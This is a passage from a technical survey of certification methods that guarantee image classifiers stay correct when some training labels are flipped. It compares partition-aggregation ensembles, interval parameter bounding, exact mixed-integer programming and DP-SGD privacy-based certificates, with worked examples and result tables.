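The rule that assigns examples to parts must ignore the labels, because otherwise a flip could move an example from one part to another and change two votes. SS-DPA, the semi-supervised version for label-flipping attacks, sorts the training inputs by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn, which also makes the parts equal in size.

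Since the attacker cannot change the inputs, every network may use all of them without their labels, in addition to the labelled examples in its own part. Levine and Feizi train one feature extractor on all the unlabelled inputs and share it among the networks, which saves computation.

The proof also requires deterministic training, so that a part with unchanged labels always produces the same network. Ordinary training shuffles the data and starts from random weights, so retraining on an untouched part could change its vote. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples before training and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, because networks that share a seed tend to make the same mistakes. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, using different seeds raised the accuracy of the vote from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the individual networks became slightly less accurate.

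The table shows their results for SS-DPA. The median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Task and number of parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST, 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
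| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs (43 classes), 400 | 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

No radius can exceed k/2, and on CIFAR-10 the medians for 50 and 250 parts are about at that limit. The median of 25 for 50 parts is slightly too high, because under the tie rule a unanimous vote certifies 25 flips only for class 0 and 24 for every other class. The published medians probably give the smallest attack size that the certificates don't cover.

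### How much of the lead over the 2020 method comes from voting

Levine and Feizi compare their medians of 645 flips on MNIST and 392 on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 200 and fewer than 175, respectively, for Rosenfeld and colleagues. The two methods used different features and classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

On MNIST, the 2020 classifier used only 30 simple features and got fewer than 60% of the test images right. Its certified accuracy therefore falls below 50% once a small share of those correct predictions lose their certificates, at about 120 flips (interpolated). Half of its correct predictions remain certified up to about 385 flips at a noise rate of 0.05. SS-DPA used features from RotNet, the network that learns from rotated images, and trained further network layers on each part's labels.

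On CIFAR-10, both methods put linear classifiers on SimCLR features, so the voters are not deep networks trained on the labels, although the theorem would allow them. The 2020 classifier reduced its features to 128 and was roughly 72% accurate, compared with 89% for the vote. Half of its correct predictions survive about 245 flips.

The loose KL formula may explain much of the remaining difference. If the 2020 radii came from that formula and λ was fixed, they can validly be doubled, which would raise the CIFAR-10 median to at least 350, close to SS-DPA's 392.

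A special version of SS-DPA for the handwritten ones and sevens shows how much the features can contribute. Levine and Feizi sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters and gave each of 13,007 voters a single labelled example. Each voter assigns that example's label to every image in the same cluster and the opposite label to the rest, so the labels only determine which cluster is which digit. This classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction withstands 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The best 2020 result at 2,000 flips was 63.8%.

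The vote in this version is a sum of labels with weights of equal size, so it is linear in the labels, and sorting would give the same radius.

### What partitioning costs

Each network trains on only a small share of the labels, which can greatly reduce accuracy if the networks don't share features. Levine and Feizi also tested DPA, their method for attackers who can insert or delete training examples. Its networks can't share features learned from the whole dataset, because the inputs may be poisoned too. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, DPA's vote was 44.5% accurate, half the figure for SS-DPA. DPA's highest median certificate was nine insertions or deletions, with 50 parts and 70.2% accuracy.

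The loss in accuracy is worse on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. A single network was 52.5% accurate. Voting among three networks lowered this to 35.9%, and voting among 16, which can certify a radius of at most eight, lowered it to 18.3%.

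Training time is less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of parts grew, and trained all 16 networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large network. The 1,000 linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 took about 0.33 minutes each, or five and a half hours in total on one graphics processor, not counting the feature extractor.

Partition aggregation also understates robustness by assuming that one flip always changes a vote. This is reasonable for a network trained on 20 labels but very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. Wang and Feizi saw signs of this pessimism when they attacked their ensembles with a backdoor, adding a black square to training images and relabelling them as the target class. With 32 poisoned images, four times the largest possible radius for 16 parts, the attack succeeded on 22.5% of test images, compared with 70.3% for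 the single network. This was one simple attack, so it is weak evidence about the worst case.

Later methods also improve the voting scheme itself. Wang and Feizi mention Finite Aggregation, which lets the training sets overlap in a structured way, and Run-Off Election, which adds a second round of voting. Both give larger certified radii than DPA.

### Computing the number of flips for each part

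EnsembleCert, by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, replaces the one-flip assumption with a calculation for each part. For part i and class c, let ρ(i, c) be the smallest number of flips in that part that would make its classifier vote for c. The attacker wants the cheapest set of changes that lets some rival overtake the winner, and has three useful options:

- Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two.
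- Moving a vote from the winner to a third class closes it by one.
- Moving a vote from a third class to the rival also closes it by one.

The attacker chooses at most one option for each part. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem in which an option's weight is the number of flips it needs and its value is how much it closes the gap. Because the gap is never larger than the number of parts, dynamic programming solves the problem in about k² steps for each rival. The certified radius is one less than the smallest total number of flips that closes the gap for any rival.

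In the email example, "legitimate" has to make up six votes to tie with "spam", and a tie is enough for it to win. Suppose a spam voter switches to "legitimate" after 10 flips in its part of the data and to "newsletter" after 7, and a newsletter voter switches to "legitimate" after 2. The attack that needs the fewest flips moves all three newsletter votes to "legitimate" with 6 flips, one spam vote to "legitimate" with 10 and one spam vote to "newsletter" with 7. After these 23 flips, "spam" and "legitimate" have 12 votes each. If making "newsletter" win would take more flips, the radius is 22, compared with 2 from counting votes alone.

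The method needs ρ(i, c), or at least a lower bound on it, for every part i and class c. Mohgaonkar and colleagues mostly get these from ScaLabelCert, their certificate for infinitely wide networks. With more than two classes, finding the smallest number of label flips that forces a particular class is NP-hard, so they compute a lower and an upper bound. The resulting bounds on the ensemble's radius nearly coincide in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, certifying one test image took about 5 seconds with 50 parts and just under 2 minutes with 500.

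The gain over counting votes is largest when there are few parts. With more parts, each part is smaller, so one flip becomes enough to change its vote and the two certificates converge.

### Fewer parts, or none

Splitting the data into more parts increases the radius computed under the one-flip assumption, but it can reduce the true radius. Using kernel regression with strong regularization (λ = 100) on CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the median certified radius fell from 219 flips with 10 parts to 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

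These medians cover only the correctly classified images, which makes them larger than medians over the whole test set. Even so, 219 is well below the 392 flips that SS-DPA certified with 1,000 parts and a different kind of linear classifier. The experiment varies the number of parts for one learning method, so it doesn't show that ten parts give the best certificate available on CIFAR-10.

Splitting the data can reduce robustness. Suppose 99 relevant training emails are all labelled "spam", and each part's classifier returns the majority label in its part. An attacker can overturn the vote by flipping a bare majority of the labels in a bare majority of the parts. This can take fewer than half of all the labels, just as a party can win most electoral districts with a minority of all votes.

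| Number of parts | Emails per part | Radius from counting votes | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 49 |
| 3 | 33 | 1 | 33 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
| 33 | 3 | 16 | 33 |
| 99 | 1 | 49 | 49 |

With 11 parts, the attacker wins six of them with five flips each, so 30 flips are enough. The single majority vote over all 99 emails withstands 49 flips.

Partitioning can still help when the learning method is fragile. A weakly regularized classifier may give a few labels very large weights, but in an ensemble each of those labels can affect only one vote. Consistent with this, Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that with λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median certified radius grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed as λ increased, somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

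In experiments across several datasets and types of base model, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than its ensemble. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA with a feature extractor from the same source could not certify beyond 500 flips because it had 1,000 parts, while the single very wide network certified up to 1,000 flips. But this comparison is possible only for models with a useful certificate of their own, and the single model here is linear in the labels.

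### The 2020 classifier as a base model

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also used Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifier as the base model on CIFAR-10. Computing the flips for each part again gave much higher certified accuracy than counting votes, and a single smoothed classifier again did better than an ensemble of them.

The sizes of these gains need checking, because the appendix gives the radius formula for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. For the same bound on the votes, the two-class radius is about 1.5 times the ten-class radius at a noise rate of 0.012, 2.2 times at 0.1 and almost 18 times at 0.4. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the reported radii are larger than the derivation supports.

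The radii may still be valid at noise rates up to about 7%. In that range, the two-class formula overstates the correct KL radius by less than a factor of two, and a defender can double the correct radius when λ is fixed. At higher rates, doubling no longer offsets the error. The mistake affects both the single classifier and the ensemble, but not necessarily by the same factor, so their ranking would also need recalculating. Sorting would show whether the single classifier's radii are valid.

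### Which classifier the guarantee covers

Partition aggregation gives deep networks the same kind of guarantee that the 2020 method gave linear classifiers. The guarantee is deterministic and pointwise, and assumes nothing about how the data arose. Partition aggregation also needs no formula for the effect of a label, so it covers networks whose hidden layers are trained on the labels.

The guarantee applies to the vote, however, so a defender has to deploy the whole ensemble to get it. The 2020 certificate can cover a model that the defender might have used anyway, because with ten classes and a fixed λ its predictions are those of ordinary ridge regression. An ensemble of networks each trained on a thousandth of the labels can behave very differently from one network trained on all of them. The difference in accuracy may be small with good shared features, as on CIFAR-10, but on the reduced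 ImageNet photographs, using even three parts lowered accuracy by more than 16 percentage points.

The vote also provides no certificate for the single network. That network may be more robust than the ensemble, as in the toy example, or one flipped label may change its prediction. A defender who wants to deploy it needs a bound on how much flipped labels can affect its training.

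## Bounding or randomizing the training run itself

Flipping a few training labels can change the weights of a network trained on the whole dataset. A defender can certify such a network by bounding all the weights that training could produce, by solving exactly for the most damaging outcome, or by adding enough noise to training that a few labels hardly affect the result. All three approaches apply to finite networks whose hidden layers learn from the labels.

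### A box around the reachable weights

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, enclose the possible weights in a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for every weight. The box starts as a single point because the attacker cannot change the starting weights. Before each gradient step, the defender chooses the number n of labels in the batch that may be false, and then does the following:

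1. For each example, find limits on the gradient that hold for all weights in the box, first with the observed label and then with either label.
2. For each weight, find the n examples whose gradient limits a flip could raise the most, and add those increases to the sum of the upper limits. Do the same in the other direction for the lower limits.
3. Divide by the batch size to get limits on the average gradient.
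4. Use the largest possible gradient to update the lower end of the box and the smallest to update the upper end.

The limits come from interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, multiplying a number between 2 and 3 by a number between −1 and 4 gives a result between −3 and 12. After the last training step, the defender computes the range of each class's score over the whole box. A prediction is safe if the lowest possible score of its class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The same box works for every test input, so the defender trains only once.

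Suppose the two-weight network f(x) = abx is trained on ten examples, all at x = 1 and all labelled 1, and at most one label is false. Both weights start at ½, so the score is 0.25. With half the squared error as the loss, an example with label y has a gradient of ½(0.25 − y) for either weight, which is −0.375 if y is 1 and 0.125 if y is 0. The average gradient is therefore −0.375 with no flips and −0.325 with one. With a step size of ½, each weight moves to between 0.6625 and 0.6875.

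Label flips can change a gradient by only a limited amount, so the defender can leave the training procedure unchanged. An attacker who inserts arbitrary examples could produce gradients of any size, so the defender has to clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ, and the certificate then covers only a network trained with the same clipping. With κ = 0.5 and one replaced example, the average gradient above lies between −0.3875 and −0.2875, a box twice as wide as for one flipped label.

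### Why the box never shrinks

Continuing the example for four more steps gives these ranges, rounded to two decimals.

| Step | Range of each weight | Range of the score | Actual score with one flip | Actual score with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.65 to 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.85 to 1.04 | 0.72 to 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.76 to 1.18 | 0.58 to 1.39 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
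| 5 | 0.47 to 1.43 | 0.22 to 2.04 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The lower limit on the score is above the threshold of one half after steps 2, 3 and 4, so the prediction is certified against one flipped label if training stops at any of those steps. After step 5 the limit no longer guarantees anything, although the actual score with one flipped label is 0.90 and still rising.

Each step widens the box by the step size times the width of the gradient range. Neither quantity can be negative, so the box can never become narrower. In real training, different runs often move closer together near a solution, because updates lower weights that are too high and raise weights that are too low. The box calculation misses this because it combines the highest weight with the gradient that would raise it most, even if that gradient occurs only at the lowest weight.

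More training data delays the failure but does not prevent it. In this example, the width roughly doubles at each step once the weights are near 1. With a thousand times as many training examples, one flip initially has a thousandth of the effect, but this allows only about ten more steps, and ordinary training takes thousands.

Other approximations also widen the box. The calculation lets the attacker choose the n worst examples separately for each weight, even though the worst examples for one weight are usually not the worst for another. Sosnin and colleagues also note that interval bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth. For networks with more than two classes, their limits allow each entry of a false label to be 0 or 1 independently, so a false label could mark an example as belonging to every class at once, or to none.

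The number n applies to each batch, so with small batches a defender has to allow for many more false labels than the certificate covers. To certify ten flips in a dataset of 60,000 labels with batches of 128, the defender has to allow ten false labels in each of the 469 batches, or nearly 4,700 in total. Putting all the data in a single batch avoids this excess.

### What parameter bounding has certified

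Sosnin and colleagues tested label flips on the ten MNIST digits, which they first reduced to 32 features with PCA. They trained for three passes with all 60,000 examples in one batch, so there were only three gradient steps. Each step took 1.6 seconds with the bounds and 1.1 seconds without.

They compared their certified accuracy with the published curves for the 2020 method and for partition aggregation. Parameter bounding did better than the 2020 method only when few labels were flipped, and it did not beat partition aggregation at any number of flips. The 2020 classifier is a weak baseline on this task because it made many errors even before the attack.

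The other experiment with flipped labels used images of the retina. A network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 units classified the scans as normal or abnormal. Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained it without the rarest disease, then trained only the dense layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of them showing that disease. Certified accuracy stayed above the accuracy of the pre-trained network until about 600 labels per batch could be false. Beyond that point, leaving out the suspect images would give the defender a better guarantee.

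This is a large number of flips, but most of the network was frozen. The defender also has to trust the labels used in pre-training. Computing the bounds made each training step take almost ten times as long (0.96 seconds instead of 0.10), whereas the overhead in the paper's other experiments was about a factor of two or less.

Bounds can stay useful for more training steps if the attack is weaker. On a household electricity dataset with about two million records, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden units for about 200 steps in batches of 10,000. In one setting, the attacker could change 100 records per batch but move each input value by only 0.01. A flipped class label is a much larger change. On a toy problem with two classes, allowing five flipped labels widened the bounds about as much as allowing small changes to the inputs of 200 examples.

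Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the guarantees become empty within a few iterations, especially with many classes. They also used parameter bounding to certify the finite networks in a partition aggregation ensemble. Partitioning partly undermines the bounding, because splitting 60,000 labels into 50 parts gives each label 50 times as much weight in its network's average gradient.

### Better shapes than a box

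*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to other enclosures of the reachable weights and other changes to the data. A polytope, a region with flat sides, can capture relations between weights, such as one always being larger than another. A set of equations with some whole-number variables can describe the reachable weights even more precisely. Both require the defender to solve optimization problems during training, and the problems with whole-number variables are NP-hard.

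In the example with two weights, the weights start equal and receive the same updates, so a always equals b, but the box also contains points where they differ. If the defender keeps this relation and computes the range of each new weight directly, instead of adding separate ranges for the old weight and the gradient, the limits match the actual scores in the table at every step. The guarantee is therefore lost at step 5 only because of the box.

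The same framework covers removing examples, which matters when someone asks a company to delete their data. Removing n examples from a batch of b can raise the average gradient for a weight to at most the average of the b − n largest gradients for that weight. Replacing examples requires clipping, as before.

All these certificates assume that the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the step size stay the same under attack. A defender can meet these conditions by fixing the random seed and choosing the settings without using the suspect labels.

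Sosnin and colleagues suggest a weaker guarantee against an attacker who does not know the order of the data. If the false labels are spread at random across batches, a defender can bound the number in each batch with high probability and so certify more flips in total, but the certificate then has a chance of failing.

### Solving the whole training run exactly

A box loses information at every step. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, avoid this by putting the whole training run into one optimization problem. For label flips, its main parts are:

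- a yes-or-no variable for each training example that records whether the attacker changed it, with a limit n on their sum;
- the label that each example has after the attack;
- the scores, the loss and the gradients at every training step, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit on each example;
- the equation that computes the next weights from the current ones;
- the final network's prediction for each test input.

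The solver searches for the labels that cause the most test errors. Because the same changed labels enter every step, n is the number of flips in the whole dataset, which avoids the waste of counting them separately in each batch. The certificate is collective when there are many test inputs and pointwise when there is only one.

Every complete solution the solver finds is a working attack, and every bound it proves is a valid certificate. The certificate is exact when the best attack matches the bound. If the solver runs out of time before then, the defender still has a guarantee, but it may understate the network's robustness.

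The problem grows quickly because it describes every training step. With 1,000 training examples, 100 hidden units and 100 steps on the full dataset, the ReLU units alone need 10 million yes-or-no variables. LabelCert, the exact method for infinitely wide networks, needs only three per label because it describes only the end of training.

The method has not yet certified a network with a hidden layer. Its formulation allows ReLU networks, but all the experiments used a single linear layer. The label-flipping test used 100 training points in two interlocking half-moon shapes, with nine features computed from each point's coordinates. The model was trained with the hinge loss, so its score was not linear in the labels. Within one hour on eight processor threads, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for up to five flips.

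Brute force, meaning retraining on every possible set of flipped labels, would handle almost as many flips. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five of 100 labels, and retraining a linear model with nine features takes very little time. The solver already retrains many models in parallel to look for strong attacks. For up to about four flips, this search can cover every possible attack, which is enough to prove the answer.

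The difficulty depends on more than the number of changed labels. On a regression task with 320 training examples, Sosnin and colleagues found the worst attack that changed 50 labels by up to 0.5 each, where the goal was to raise the loss throughout training. The attack made the loss oscillate instead of settling. The model was a linear regression trained on squared error, so its predictions were linear in the labels. For an attack on a single prediction, sorting the label weights would have given the exact answer without a solver.

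Existing parameter-bounding methods certified 0% accuracy in all these experiments, because changing one example has a large effect in such a small dataset. Interval bounds need thousands of examples per batch to be useful, while the exact method has so far been practical only with a few hundred examples in total.

### Moving the noise from the labels to the gradients

Differential privacy makes it possible to certify training without tracking the weights. At each gradient step, DP-SGD, the standard private training method, randomly selects which examples to include in the batch, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides much of that movement.

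The result is similar to smoothing over labels, since both use a majority vote over all possible training runs and a certificate that depends only on the vote share. But DP-SGD adds the noise to the gradients and doesn't change the labels the defender observed.

If a vote against the winner has probability u before one example changes, differential privacy keeps its probability to at most

e^ε u + δ

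afterwards, where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. Applying this limit once for each of r changed examples gives a probability of at most

e^(rε) u + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((r−1)ε)),

and the majority is safe if this is below one half. With δ = 0, this is the likelihood-ratio bound for label smoothing, with e^ε in place of (1 − q)/q.

This step-by-step argument gives away robustness, because the worst first change and the worst second change may not be possible together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead analyses all r changes at once. It uses a privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. If δᵣ(ε) is the profile for r changes and p is the winner's original vote share, then its share after the attack is at least

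e^(−ε)(p − δᵣ(ε)).

The defender picks the ε that makes this largest and certifies the prediction if the result is above one half. With more than two classes, using the runner-up's vote share can improve the certificate.

Partition aggregation fits the same formula if we treat the defender as picking one of N parts at random and using the network trained on it. Changing r examples alters at most r of the N parts, so the profile is r/N for every ε ≥ 0. The winning class keeps a share of at least p − r/N, which gives the usual rule that the radius is about half the winner's lead in votes.

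### How many changes the gradient noise can cover

The 2026 experiments used a ResNet18 network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. On CIFAR-10, each step used an average of 128 of the 50,000 images, and the noise was three times the maximum length of one example's gradient. The main results are for 8 passes through the data, or about 3,100 steps.

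At these settings, each step behaves much like one that uses the full dataset and adds more Gaussian noise. Combining all the steps with this approximation gives a simple certificate for r added or removed examples:

r < 21 Φ⁻¹(p).

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula for noise on test inputs, with the number of changed examples replacing the length of the change. The factor of 21 is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of passes, so training four times as long halves the radius.

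The defender has to estimate p by counting the votes of many trained networks. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* uses standard confidence limits for this, so its certificates hold only with high probability. The paper says many models are needed but gives no number. If 1,000 networks all agree, the formula above certifies about 51 added or removed examples at 99.9% confidence. Applying the one-example guarantee repeatedly, with δ set to a typical 10⁻⁵, would certify only about 28.

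A flipped label counts as two changes here, because it removes the example with the old label and adds one with the new label. The 51 changes therefore cover about 25 flips. If the same number of networks all agree, label smoothing at a noise rate of 0.4 certifies 37 flips and partition aggregation certifies at least 499, although full agreement is probably least realistic under label smoothing.

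Even if the defender trained 100,000 networks and they all agreed, the DP-SGD figure would rise only to about 39 flips. Training each network also takes a lot of computation, because the experiments used 50 randomly altered copies of every image to offset some of the accuracy lost to the noise. Eight passes through CIFAR-10 therefore process about 20 million images per network, or 20 billion for 1,000 networks, though the defender can train the networks in parallel.

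The paper reports higher certified accuracy than earlier privacy-based certificates for DP-SGD. It also corrects an error in one of them, by Liu and colleagues in 2023. Their proof assumed that changing r examples moves the sum of the clipped gradients no further than changing one does, but the sum can move up to r times as far.

The guarantee is tight if the defender knows only the vote share, so a better privacy analysis could not improve it much. Like the other voting certificates, it does not cover any single network.

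### Comparison with the 2020 certificate

The table compares these approaches with Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate. The last column gives the sizes of the largest training sets used in the relevant experiments, not theoretical limits.

| Method | Deterministic? | Exact? | Covers the network as normally trained? | Training set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 label smoothing | Yes | No | No, only a linear classifier on frozen features | 60,000 |
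| Parameter bounding | Yes | No | Yes, but useful bounds need large batches and few steps | 60,000 for label flips, about 2 million for small changes to inputs |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes, if the solver finishes | Yes in principle, but tested only on linear models | 100 for label flips, 320 for regression |
| DP-SGD with privacy profiles | No, high probability | No | No, it needs clipping, noise and a vote | 60,000 |

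Parameter bounding comes closest to certifying an ordinary deep network, since it is deterministic and needs only one training run. But the MNIST result covers 60,000 labels because training stopped after three steps, and the retina result covers hundreds of flips because most of the network was frozen. DP-SGD allows thousands of training steps on all layers, but it requires training many networks, and its certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

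More computing power would help each method differently. Doubling the number of DP-SGD networks adds only a few changes to the radius. In parameter bounding, a faster computer does not stop the box from widening, so the extra computation would have to go into tighter enclosures, such as those that track how weights move together. The exact method already keeps all of those relations, but its search can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.
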